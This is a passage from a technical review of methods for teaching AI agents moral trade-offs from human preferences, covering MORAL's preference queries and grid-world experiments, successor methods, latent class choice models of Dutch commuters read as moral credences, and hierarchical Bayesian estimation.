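In the promise dilemma, each theory then gives the action it favours a score of 1, so an agent that weights the theories equally is indifferent between the actions. The rescaling in variance voting gives the same result.

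Peschl and colleagues argue that learning weights from preferences makes their method less vulnerable to rewards that are difficult to compare. This is plausible as a claim about behaviour, because if D's scores are too large, the person's answers will lower D's weight. But the learned weight then reflects the scale of D's scores as well as how much D matters to her, so nobody can read it as a measure of importance without knowing how the engineer scaled the rewards.

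The weights are not credences either. The prior is uniform over all vectors of non-negative weights with length at most 1, which for two rewards is a quarter of a disc. Both mean weights start at 0.42. With the normalised promise scores, a preference for breaking the promise moves them to 0.47 for U and 0.38 for D. These add up to 0.85, and the method doesn't require them to add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum would give 0.55 and 0.45, but these would still be trade-off weights. The model assigns probabilities to ways of balancing U against D, and none of these is the probability that U is true.

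A longer weight vector describes a person who applies her values more consistently. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 rank every pair of trajectories the same way as weights of 0.2 and 0.1, but in the normalised dilemma they give a probability of 0.57, rather than 0.52, that the person prefers breaking the promise. The posterior therefore covers both her values and how reliably she applies them.

### Choosing the question

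Before asking, the agent doesn't know which answer it will get. The volume-removal rule gives each pair of trajectories a score based on the less helpful of the two possible answers:

score(i, j) = min( E[1 − P(i ≻ j | w)], E[1 − P(j ≻ i | w)] )

E is the average over the current posterior. The first term is large when many plausible weights make an answer of i unlikely, so it measures how much of the posterior that answer would remove. The second term does the same for j. The agent asks about the pair with the highest score, so that either answer removes much of the posterior.

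The simpler model, with a single weight w on U distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, illustrates the rule. With the original, unnormalised scores, the average predicted probability of preferring to break the promise is 0.60, so the rule gives the pair 0.40. For the graver promise, which D scores at 3, the average probability is 0.42, so the rule gives that pair 0.42. The rule therefore picks the graver promise, which is sensible because people with different weights disagree more about it.

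The rule has a flaw in this form. If the two trajectories are identical, every set of weights predicts a 50–50 answer and the pair gets the highest possible score, 0.5, although the answer would teach the agent nothing. In their implementation, Peschl and colleagues estimate the posterior with a simpler function in place of the Bradley-Terry probability:

P̂(i ≻ j | w) = min(1, exp(w · [r(i) − r(j)]))

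If the search for questions also uses this function, the flaw disappears. The identical pair scores 0, the original promise 0.12 and the more serious promise 0.23.

Comparing all possible pairs of trajectories would take too long, so the agent samples pairs from its recent behaviour and keeps the best pair it has found since the last question. It can therefore ask only about things it already does. An agent that has never tried helping strangers will not find out how much the person values it, and its policy and weights may settle on a poor combination in which they reinforce each other. Peschl and colleagues reduce this risk by rewarding the policy for some randomness. For environments where important events are rare, they suggest adding a separate exploration policy to generate the questions.

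### A compromise between demonstrators

The reward for randomness also gives the trained policy a neat interpretation. Suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the agent maximises its weighted reward plus a bonus of −log π for each action. Peschl and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is

π* = argmin over π of Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(π(τ) ‖ pᵢ(τ))

where pᵢ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under demonstrator i's learned reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical, and here it becomes large when the agent often does things that a demonstrator would hardly ever do. The policy is therefore the one that departs least from the demonstrators overall, with departures from the more heavily weighted demonstrators counting for more.

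The proof starts from the divergence for demonstrator i, which is the expected sum of log π − rᵢ over the trajectory, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Since the weights sum to 1, the weighted average of these divergences is the expected sum of log π minus the weighted reward, plus another constant. Minimising that is the same as maximising the weighted reward plus the randomness bonus.

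In the promise dilemma with its original scores and equal weights, the theorem's policy breaks the promise with probability 0.62, as does one person who gives U and D equal trade-off weights. Copying one of the two demonstrators at random would break it with probability 0.57. The weighted divergence is 0.246 for the theorem's policy and 0.251 for random copying.

The theorem describes an idealised version of the method. The prior allows weights that do not sum to 1. If they sum to s instead, the result holds only when the bonus for randomness is multiplied by s. The experiments used a multiplier of 0.25 throughout. Normalising the rewards also changes the distributions pᵢ, because smaller rewards imply less consistent demonstrators.

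### Tests in two small worlds

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, with programs supplying both the demonstrations and the answers. In the first, Emergency, an agent has 75 steps in a 6 × 6 room containing six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher and nothing for rescuing people. The agent learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations of rescuing them. The program answering the agent's questions chose whichever trajectory saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

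For comparison, they trained an agent with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method that learns a single reward function from comparisons alone.

| Method | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

Both agents saved nearly everyone, but MORAL's spent more than three times as long fighting the fire. With only 10 comparisons, it already saved people consistently, at the expense of some time at the extinguisher. MORAL's smaller number of comparisons is less impressive because it also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward. It needed its 25 answers only to balance two known rewards, while the other method had to learn from its answers what mattered.

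The answering program gave rescue absolute priority, much as some moral theories give duties priority over benefits. A weighted sum can reproduce this priority in Emergency only because the time at the extinguisher is limited. If the lesser value could accumulate without limit, enough of it would outweigh a life under any fixed weights.

The second world, Delivery, is a 16 × 16 grid where the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. The grid also contains eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. A hand-written reward covers deliveries. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues repeated the second stage with different target ratios between delivering, helping and cleaning, using every combination of the numbers 1 to 3. Each run used 25 comparisons, and in each comparison the program chose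 the trajectory whose proportions were closer to the target by KL divergence.

Most of the trained policies came very close to their targets. They covered a wide range of trade-offs, and few were worse than another policy on every objective. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, since the delivery reward does not account for vases, but some agents made a reasonable number of deliveries and avoided the vases too.

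Closeness to a ratio is an odd measure of whether an agent has understood someone's priorities, because it ignores how much the agent achieves. With a target of 3:1:1, the program prefers a trajectory with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a trajectory with six, two and three, which does more of everything but in proportions slightly off the target. A person who cared about how much the agent achieved might have answered differently. The same measure was also used to evaluate the finished policies, so their near-perfect matches show that the method can reach a requested balance.

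Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences also did worse than MORAL in Delivery, even with 5,000 comparisons. It only loosely matched the requested priorities, and in two of the three settings it did not learn to avoid vases. The design of the comparison again favours MORAL. The other method had no demonstrations of vase avoidance, so Peschl and colleagues trained it to prefer trajectories close to MORAL's average results.

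Another test used hostile answers, with the program always preferring the trajectory that broke *more* vases. The agent had only the two demonstrators' rewards. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both demonstrators avoided vases and the weights cannot be negative, so no combination of their rewards favours breaking them. As Peschl and colleagues point out, this protection depends on every reward producing safe behaviour. The same mechanism would prevent well-meaning answers from correcting a fault that all the demonstrators share.

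In all these tests, a single source answers the comparisons. Several demonstrators contribute values, but whoever makes the comparisons determines how much each demonstrator's values count, and MORAL provides no procedure for choosing that person.

### Whether chosen questions beat random ones

Choosing questions by volume removal takes more computation than choosing them at random, but it worked better in Delivery. The agent's behaviour came closer to the target as the number of questions increased. With random questions, the behaviour improved less, and 50 questions gave worse results than 25. Peschl and colleagues suspect that random pairs of the agent's own trajectories are often too similar to be informative.

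They also replaced some of the 50 answers with random ones. Replacing 10% made the agent's behaviour much less accurate, and further noise did less damage. Chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with no noise.

People answering moral questions may be unreliable in more systematic ways. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined active learning's assumptions that preferences are stable, that the learner uses the right kind of model, and that noise is limited. Their motivating example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, described by features such as years of life gained and number of dependants. They simulated people who answer 5 to 50 such comparisons, then measured how well the learner predicted another 1,000 answers. One active method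 selected the pair closest to the learner's current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian method, selected the pair whose answer should provide the most information.

When the simulated person's priorities changed partway through, the results depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With 5 features, the Bayesian method generally recovered well. Even after a switch to entirely new priorities, it overtook random questions within 20 comparisons. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse, having based their questions on answers that no longer applied.

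The second problem arises when people do not add up weighted considerations. Someone might use a few if–then rules, or care more about a patient's dependants when the patient is young. The learner in these simulations always assumed a weighted sum, as MORAL does. When the person relied on many interactions between features, or on information the learner lacked, active questions lost most of their advantage. With if–then rules and few features, active questions were sometimes worse than random ones.

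Keswani and colleagues also separated two kinds of noise. In the first, the person has fixed weights but makes errors, mostly when the options are close. This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of this noise. In the second, the weights vary from one question to the next, and choosing questions actively gave almost no benefit. The second kind seems to better describe someone who is torn between moral outlooks and leans towards welfare in one case and duties in the next. MORAL's noise test replaced answers at random, which doesn't resemble either kind.

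These simulations included no human participants, so they show when active learning can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They also suggest that the setup in Delivery favoured active learning, since the program there had a target that never changed.

### Successors to MORAL

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robots instead of grid worlds and included MORAL in its comparisons. On a task with a hopping robot, MORAL's results improved until about the middle of training and then steadily declined. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to MORAL's fixed reward functions, which are unreliable in situations the demonstrations never covered, and the policy reaches such situations as it improves. This fits what Peschl and colleagues had noticed when they retrained policies on learned rewards. On a task with a running robot, MORAL's learned trade-off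 weights collapsed during training.

However, the scoring put MORAL at a disadvantage. LEMUR trains six policies with different trade-offs, and its score for each teacher came from whichever policy served that teacher best, while MORAL's one policy had to serve both teachers.

LEMUR replaces demonstrations with comparisons. Each teacher compares short segments of behaviour, and the agent fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. It keeps collecting answers during training and recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience whenever the reward models change. The segments come from an initial exploration phase in which the agent seeks out varied situations, so the comparisons can cover behaviour that its current policies never produce. Peschl and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy.

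Adikari and colleagues found that, with such varied material, asking about the most uncertain of many candidate pairs was only slightly better than picking pairs at random, while showing longer segments helped more. The contrast with Delivery is probably due to the pool of questions, since choosing carefully matters most when the typical question is a bad one. The task may also contribute, because the answers in LEMUR have to train whole reward models, while those in MORAL only adjust a few weights.

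Adikari and colleagues also ran a small test with human answers, which MORAL's experiments lacked. Two of the researchers acted as teachers for the running robot, one preferring speed and the other calm movement. Each answered 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and LEMUR produced a policy that balanced the two styles. The teachers knew the method and followed written instructions, so the test gives little evidence about how ordinary people would answer, and none about moral questions.

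LEMUR offers a set of policies and lets each user select the one that suits them, rather than learning how much each teacher should count. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose automating that choice. Their agent would learn many policies in advance and switch between them according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, but they have not yet tested the idea. Both approaches work best when each person has their own agent. A single agent acting for people who disagree still has to strike a balance between them.

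In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) include a set of weights with each comparison. For example, a person might judge which of two drives is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%. From these answers, the agent learns a reward for each objective and a policy that can follow any weights it is given. The method does not learn the weights themselves, so they have to come from another source.

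All of these methods assume that a person can say which option is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. In their framework, a person can prefer either option, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Other methods usually discard such cases or force a choice.

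Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the logit rule. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options, one for each objective. The scores for preferring the first or second option are plus and minus half the sum of the differences. Indifference has a constant score α. The score for incomparability is

γ × √d × std(δ) + β

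where d is the number of objectives, std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, γ is the person's sensitivity to conflict, and β here is her general tendency to call options incomparable, not the choice consistency parameter. The standard deviation is large when the objectives point in opposite directions.

In the promise dilemma, breaking the promise is better by 2 under U and worse by 1 under D. With γ = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0, the person calls the options incomparable with probability 0.71. She prefers breaking the promise with probability 0.14, prefers keeping it with probability 0.05, and is indifferent in the remaining cases. If she had to prefer one option, she would choose breaking the promise with probability 0.73. MORAL would treat that answer as ordinary evidence about her trade-off weights, even though she usually thinks neither option is better.

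The richer answers are harder to learn from. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every model that treats incomparability sensibly leads to a non-convex fitting problem, so a standard fitting procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The richer answers also change what the agent learns. It gets a separate scale for each objective and can use these to work out which policies no other policy beats on every objective, but it gets no weights for choosing among those policies. In the promise dilemma, it would learn that breaking and keeping the promise are both defensible, and would need some other basis for deciding which to do.

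## Estimating moral classes from survey choices

Unlike the methods that learn from comparisons, which put many questions to one person or a few teachers, a survey puts a few questions to many people. An analyst can then look for groups of respondents who weigh the same considerations differently. Economists and transport researchers do this with latent class choice models, which explain choices by a small number of unobserved groups, each with its own preferences. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, proposed using such a model to make an AI system morally uncertain. Each group stands in for a moral theory, and the group's size stands in for the credence in that theory.

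### From credence to class share

The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness needs each theory's scores and a credence in each theory, and Martinho and colleagues estimate both from choices. The utility that a group of people attaches to an action replaces the action's choiceworthiness under a theory. The share of the population in that group replaces the credence. The rule becomes

V(a) = Σₜ P(t) × Vₜ(a)

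where P(t) is the share of class t and Vₜ(a) is the utility its members attach to action a.

Martinho and colleagues regard the first replacement as mostly a matter of wording and the second as more important. They correctly equate the share of people who adhere to a theory with the probability that a randomly chosen person adheres to it, but neither is the probability that the theory is correct.

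Each class has its own utility function, a weighted sum of an action's consequences:

Vₜ(a) = kₜ + Σₘ bₘₜ × xₘ(a)

Here xₘ(a) is the size of consequence m, such as the change in traffic deaths, bₘₜ is the weight that class t puts on it, and kₜ covers anything the listed consequences leave out. The model therefore has trade-off weights inside each class and population shares across the classes. Members of a class choose by the logit rule, and the probability that a randomly chosen person picks action a is a mixture of the class probabilities:

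P(a) = Σₜ P(t) × Pₜ(a)

Survey respondents usually answer several questions each. Vij and Hess (2025), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, give the formula for this case, on the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same from one question to the next. If yₙq is respondent n's answer to question q, the probability of all her answers is

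P(yₙ) = Σₜ P(t) × Πq Pₜ(yₙq)

The likelihood of the data set is the product of these probabilities over all respondents. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the shares and weights that make this likelihood as large as possible. The analyst chooses the number of classes, and the estimation determines their sizes and preferences.

The formula multiplies a person's answers together before adding up the classes, so when each person answers several times, it can distinguish a divided population from one whose members each feel the pull of both sides. With one answer per person, the two populations look the same, and the 62 choices of A out of 100 in the promise dilemma fitted both. If each person faced the dilemma 16 times, a follower of U would break the promise about 14 times, a follower of D about 4 times, and someone who weighs both equally about 10 times. Clusters around 14 and 4 would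 then indicate a divided population, while a single cluster around 10 would indicate that each person weighs both sides.

### Three classes of commuters

Martinho and colleagues applied the model to a 2017 choice experiment with 99 people, a roughly representative sample of regular car commuters in the Netherlands. Each respondent considered 16 proposed transport schemes and said whether they supported or opposed each one. Compared with the present situation, a scheme would raise or lower

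- vehicle tax by 300 euros a year,
- travel time by 20 minutes per working day,
- serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and
- traffic deaths by 5 a year.

The 16 schemes covered every combination of these changes. An increase counts as +1 in the utility function and a decrease as −1.

To choose the number of classes, Martinho and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter:

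BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

In this formula k is the number of parameters, N is the number of answers (here 1,584) and L is the maximised likelihood. A lower BIC is better.

| Classes | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −721.2 | 1479.3 |
| 2 | 11 | −659.6 | 1400.3 |
| 3 | 17 | −622.1 | 1369.5 |
| 4 | 23 | −595.8 | 1361.0 |

The BIC was still falling at four classes, so this criterion favors a model with at least four. Martinho and colleagues judged four or more too many to interpret meaningfully. They kept three, reasoning that a fourth class improved the log-likelihood by less than 4% of its one-class value. An agent built on this model would therefore consider three moral outlooks partly because three were easier to interpret.

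Pooling everyone's answers to the 16 yes-or-no questions gives only 16 percentages, fewer than the three-class model's 17 parameters, so the classes have to be estimated from the combinations of answers that each person gives. The estimates below use Martinho and colleagues' names for the classes.

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
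| Weight on tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Weight on travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Weight on serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Weight on deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Constant for opposing a scheme | −0.52 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The shares add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The Want-it-all's care about all four consequences, especially injuries. In the Financially-driven class, only the weight on tax is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the Efficient class, the weight on deaths is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

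These shares are rough. A share of 14% corresponds to about 14 of the 99 respondents, and its 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 21% even if the analyst knew who belonged to the class. The data also do not establish that the Efficient class is larger than the Financially-driven one.

Once the model has been fitted, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular respondent belongs to each class:

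P(t | yₙ) = P(t) × Πq Pₜ(yₙq) / Σₛ [P(s) × Πq Pₛ(yₙq)]

The class shares serve as the prior. Policy 3 lowers tax and travel time but raises injuries and deaths. The estimates imply that 92% of the Financially-driven class, 3% of the Want-it-all's and 60% of the Efficient class would support it. A respondent who supports it therefore has probabilities of 0.46, 0.07 and 0.47, respectively, of belonging to these classes. If she also opposes policy 4, which is the same except that it raises travel time, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.12 and 0.80.

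An assistant acting only for this commuter should use her own probability of 0.80 for the Efficient class, not the population's 0.22. The calculation of 0.80 assumes that the estimated shares and weights are exact. Vij and Hess tested this assumption in two surveys, one about working from home and one about COVID-19 vaccines, by repeatedly drawing new parameter values from the estimated sampling distribution and recalculating the results. Their conclusions did not change in substance, but conclusions from a sample of 99 might.

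### When the largest class is outweighed

The three classes rank the sixteen policies quite differently. Any two classes order between 28 and 33 of the 120 possible pairs in opposite ways. The ranking by share-weighted utility differs from the largest class's ranking on 10 pairs, one of which is a choice between money and lives.

Policies 3 and 10 both shorten travel time and increase injuries. Policy 3 lowers the tax and raises the number of deaths, while policy 10 does the reverse. Choosing policy 3 over policy 10 therefore saves each car owner 600 euros a year but results in ten more deaths a year.

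| | Share | Utility of policy 3 | Utility of policy 10 | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 0.139 | 1.390 | −2.608 | +0.554 |
| Want-it-all's | 0.646 | −0.515 | 0.371 | −0.572 |
| Efficient | 0.215 | 2.875 | 1.555 | +0.284 |
| Share-weighted total | 1 | 0.479 | 0.214 | +0.266 |

Policy 3 has the higher total, although the class with 65% of the population prefers policy 10. The Financially-driven class has only 14% of the population, but its estimated utilities for the two policies are so far apart that it nearly cancels out the majority, and the Efficient class then adds enough to put policy 3 ahead.

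A defender of expected choiceworthiness could accept this result because the minority classes have more at stake. This defence requires a unit of utility to mean the same in every class, but a large logit estimate may reflect consistent answers as well as strong concern.

The fitted model can also be used to average the classes' predicted choices instead of their utilities. Under the logit rule, 98% of the Financially-driven class would pick policy 3 over policy 10, as would 29% of the Want-it-all's and 79% of the Efficient class. Weighted by the class shares, that comes to 49.5% of the population, so policy 10 would narrowly win. Respondents never compared two schemes directly, so this prediction is an extrapolation, and the margin is far too small to trust. But averaging choices gives a near tie, while averaging utilities gives policy 3 a clear lead. The weights of 0.57 and 0.50 in the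 promise dilemma differed for the same reason.

In the choice model, the constant belongs to the option of opposing a scheme, but the worked calculations in the supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know* add it to the utility of every scheme. The signs of these utilities are therefore misleading, and a positive one does not indicate support. Comparisons between schemes are unaffected because each class's constant appears on both sides and cancels out.

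Whether a class supports a policy depends on how the policy's utility, after subtracting the constant, compares with the constant itself, which is the utility of opposing the policy. The model predicts that only 6% of the Want-it-all's would support policy 10, although its utility of 0.371 suggests mild approval. Without the constant, that utility is −1.149, compared with 1.52 for opposing the policy. Across the whole population, predicted support is 27% for policy 3 and 13% for policy 10. Of the 16 policies, 11 have a positive share-weighted utility, but only 5 do better than the status quo. An AI system that could keep the status quo would adopt neither policy 3 nor policy 10.

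### One average or a few classes

Martinho and colleagues imagined two AI systems that choose policies for a society, a "morally certain" one that uses the one-class model and a "morally uncertain" one that uses the three-class model. The two systems ranked the 16 policies identically. Martinho and colleagues then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies whose consequences could take any value between the original extremes, and the systems disagreed on 85 of them (1.7%).

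In the three disagreements that Martinho and colleagues examined more closely, the morally certain system chose a faster policy and the morally uncertain system chose one with fewer deaths. The two chosen policies appear to have similar utilities in all 85 disagreements. The plotted differences stay within about 0.15, while the utilities of the original 16 policies range from −3.1 to 5.5.

Disagreement was rare because each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same consequences, so the share-weighted utility is also a weighted sum of those consequences, with weights that are averages of the class weights.

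| | Tax | Travel time | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class model | −0.98 | −0.52 | −1.11 | −0.79 |
| Average of the three classes | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.43 | −1.07 |

The two rows are nearly proportional, so both systems trade off the consequences at similar rates. To prevent ten deaths a year, the one-class system would accept a tax increase of up to about 486 euros per car owner, and the three-class system would accept up to about 533 euros. They would disagree about an increase of 510 euros, but the increase in the choice between policies 3 and 10 is 600 euros, so both systems choose the lower tax.

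The averaging also means that the morally uncertain system makes exactly the same choices as a system that is certain of the weights in the bottom row. The second system is like the agent in the promise dilemma that was certain of the composite theory M.

When the two systems disagree, Martinho and colleagues think the morally uncertain one should generally prevail. They argue that a single average may overlook minority preferences, and that three classes explain the choices better than one even after the penalty for extra parameters. They also oppose modelling every person's morality separately, because such a model would probably fit the data too closely and would be slow to estimate and use, which matters if an AI system has to decide in a split second. They invoke Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation, and recommend using statistical criteria to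 decide how much moral variety to include.

The better fit is good evidence that commuters differ, but weaker evidence that the three-class system makes better decisions, because that system also acts on an average. The argument from speed depends on the form of the utilities. If they are weighted sums, an engineer can average the weights of 3 classes or of 99 people in advance, and the system will run equally fast. Speed becomes a concern if the system must hold a vote among its classes or apply complicated rules for each. As for parsimony, the criterion that Martinho and colleagues recommend was still improving when they stopped adding classes, and they did not compare their model with one in which weights vary continuously from person to person.

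A better reason to keep the classes is that they show who loses. The one-class model also ranks policy 3 above policy 10, but it doesn't show that a majority group would prefer the opposite. With the three-class model, a designer can see the conflict and consider another rule, such as a vote weighted by class share, which would choose policy 10.

### Whether a class is a moral theory

Martinho and colleagues say that a class's weights represent a "multidimensional moral theory", but they decline to match the classes with established theories such as consequentialism or deontology. They describe the classes as differing in their moral preferences in a particular context.

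Their caution is justified, since the utility function limits the possible classes. In every class, a scheme's utility is the weighted sum of its consequences, so every class is consequentialist in form. Someone who believes that no tax cut could ever justify an avoidable death would appear in the estimates as someone who puts a large weight on deaths. Martinho and colleagues suggest trying other utility functions, including models of people's aversion to taboo trade-offs.

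The classes also differ only in how much of one good they would trade for another. To prevent ten deaths a year, the Financially-driven class would accept a tax increase of about 131 euros per car owner, the Efficient class 212 euros and the Want-it-all's 875 euros. Moral theories disagree about questions such as why a death matters, and the answers can't be inferred from these figures. Two utilitarians could fall into different classes because they disagree about how much harm a higher tax does.

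Self-interest could separate them too. The questionnaire described the tax as falling on each car owner "including yourself", and travel time in the same way. A low-income commuter might oppose a scheme because she could not afford it, even if she thought it was the right policy for the country. People in the Financially-driven class may have an unusual view of what matters morally, or they may have answered with their own bills in mind. An agent that gives this class a credence of 0.14 could therefore be treating private interests as a moral view.

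Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021) note in *Models of moral decision making* that researchers originally designed choice models to analyse what is optimal for a consumer with a given budget, not what is right given the person's moral preferences and the constraints of social norms and laws. They want the field to study moral decisions more and see moral choice models as an obvious candidate for giving artificial agents a moral compass. A survey used for this purpose would have to separate what respondents think is right from what suits them.

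Even if a class had a clear moral outlook, its share would only measure how many of the people surveyed held that outlook. If the researchers had surveyed cyclists instead of car commuters, the class shares might have been very different, but the evidence about how much a tax cut matters compared with a death would have been the same. In her dissertation *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho (2022) reasonably describes the study as an empirical illustration of moral uncertainty.

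A technique from Vij and Hess could help to show whether a class shares a moral view. Suppose the commuters had also rated how far they agree that it is wrong to trade lives for money. If rₙ is respondent n's rating, the average rating for class t is

μₜ = Σₙ [P(t | yₙ) × rₙ] / Σₙ P(t | yₙ)

Each respondent counts towards a class in proportion to her probability of belonging to it. If the Want-it-all's had a much higher average than the other classes, that would suggest that principle played a part in their choices. Vij and Hess used the technique to connect choices with attitudes to home working and vaccination. They interpret the results only as associations, because an unobserved trait could influence both.

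### Later studies of moral and AI-ethics preferences

Some later researchers have still estimated a single average set of weights for all respondents. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between possible actions of an automated vehicle in 24 scenarios. The options differed in physical, psychological and environmental harm, moral responsibility, legality, and whether the person affected had already had the chance to live a full life. The estimated weights correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices not used to fit them. The researchers preferred this simple model for a proof of concept, partly because models that allow for differences between people need larger samples. Without such a model, it is hard to know how many of the wrong predictions reflect random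 answers rather than groups with opposed priorities.

Other studies estimate classes from ratings instead of choices. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Euthanasia in Türkiye* used latent class analysis of agreement with ethical statements to divide participants into three groups, of 20.3%, 52.4% and 27.4%. Members of the largest group had a 0.88 probability of agreeing that euthanasia should be legal for terminally ill patients who explicitly request it, while members of the smallest had a 0.82 probability of disagreeing. These groups resemble recognisable moral positions more closely than the commuter classes do, but the analysis gives probabilities of agreement rather than utilities that an agent could multiply by each group's share.

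The number of classes was also partly a matter of judgement in *How do transportation professionals perceive the impacts of AI applications in transportation?* (2024), where the statistical criteria supported three or four classes among 270 respondents. With three classes, attitudes to AI ethics and equity played no important part in sorting people. The researchers considered this a drawback, so they chose four classes, which brought ethics into the classification. Martinho and colleagues, by contrast, kept fewer classes than their criterion favoured because they wanted a model they could interpret.

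Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a much larger choice study, with 829 participants from the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They tested 11 principles common in AI ethics guidelines, including privacy, transparency and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Each participant imagined receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and made 11 choices between two AI systems, each described by four of the principles. They chose four classes because the BIC was lower for four than for three or five.

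The table gives the weights for five of the principles relative to solidarity, which has a weight of 0. The share-weighted column shows the result of using the shares as credences, which Carroll and colleagues did not do.

| | Privacy-centric | Balanced moderates | Ethically disengaged | Safety conscious | Share-weighted | One-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | 13% | 32% | 47% | 8% | | |
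| Privacy | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Transparency | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Responsibility | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In the largest class, only the weight on responsibility is statistically distinguishable from zero. Its members would choose the four principles they value most over the four they value least only about 55% of the time. Carroll and colleagues call this class ethically disengaged and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI, which would explain their interest in whether developers accept responsibility and legal liability.

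Near-zero weights could also come from participants who clicked through the questions without much thought, and the only attention check came at the beginning of the survey. People who value all 11 principles about equally would get near-zero weights too, since the model measures only differences between principles. An AI designer might reasonably ignore the first group's answers, but the second group cares a good deal about ethics.

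If the shares were used as credences, this class would have a credence of 0.47 but would contribute only about 4% of the combined weight on non-maleficence. The Safety conscious class, with 8% of participants, would contribute about two thirds. As a result, the share-weighted agent puts non-maleficence ahead of transparency, while the one-class model puts transparency slightly ahead. As with the commuters, a small class with large estimated weights can have more influence than a much bigger class with small ones.

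The classes are also very different from moral theories. Participants said which AI system they would prefer for their own treatment, loan application or education. Carroll and colleagues deliberately present their approach as independent of abstract moral theory, and want to give companies a commercial reason to build ethical features. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour, since people who say they value privacy still use services that put it at risk.

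Class membership depended on the situation participants considered. Averaged over the four countries, the estimates put about 17% of participants in the Safety conscious class when the AI system was for medical treatment and about 4% when it was for a bank loan. Membership also varied by country, with about 64% of Chinese participants in the Ethically disengaged class, compared with 35% of Australians. People may sensibly care more about avoiding harm in a hospital than in a bank, and a single moral theory could recommend this. An engineer who read the class shares as credences in rival theories would instead conclude that a safety-first theory is four times as likely to be true in medicine as in banking.

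## Learning individual and group values together

A latent class model gives every member of a class the same weights, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian model gives each person her own weights and treats them as draws from her group's distribution. The analyst estimates the group distribution and the individual weights together, so when one person gives only a few answers, everyone else's answers help to estimate her weights. The results are trade-off weights for individuals and an average for the group, not credences that moral theories are true.

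### Two answers and a group mean

In the promise dilemma, let w be the weight a person puts on U, with 1 − w on D. Suppose the weights in her group are normally distributed with mean m = 2/3 and standard deviation s = 1/3. At β = 1, someone with the mean weight breaks the promise with probability 0.73.

One respondent faces the dilemma twice and keeps the promise both times. Her answers alone give no usable estimate, because the lower her weight on U, the more probable they are, without limit. The group distribution counts against very low weights. Taking both into account, her most probable weight satisfies

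w = m − 3s² × n × P(A | w)

where n is the number of promises kept and P(A | w) is the probability that someone with weight w breaks the promise. (The 3 appears because A's lead over B is 3w − 1.) With these numbers, w = 2/3 − 2/3 × P(A | w). At w = 1/3 the two actions score the same, P(A | w) is 0.5, and the equation holds. Two answers have moved the estimate from 2/3 to 1/3.

Statisticians call the pull towards the group mean shrinkage. It is stronger in a group whose members are more alike.

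| Standard deviation in the group | Estimated weight on U | Probability of breaking the promise at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | −0.02 | 0.26 |

(The last estimate can fall below zero because a normal distribution has no lower limit.)

In practice the analyst does not know m and s in advance, and estimates them together with everybody's weights:

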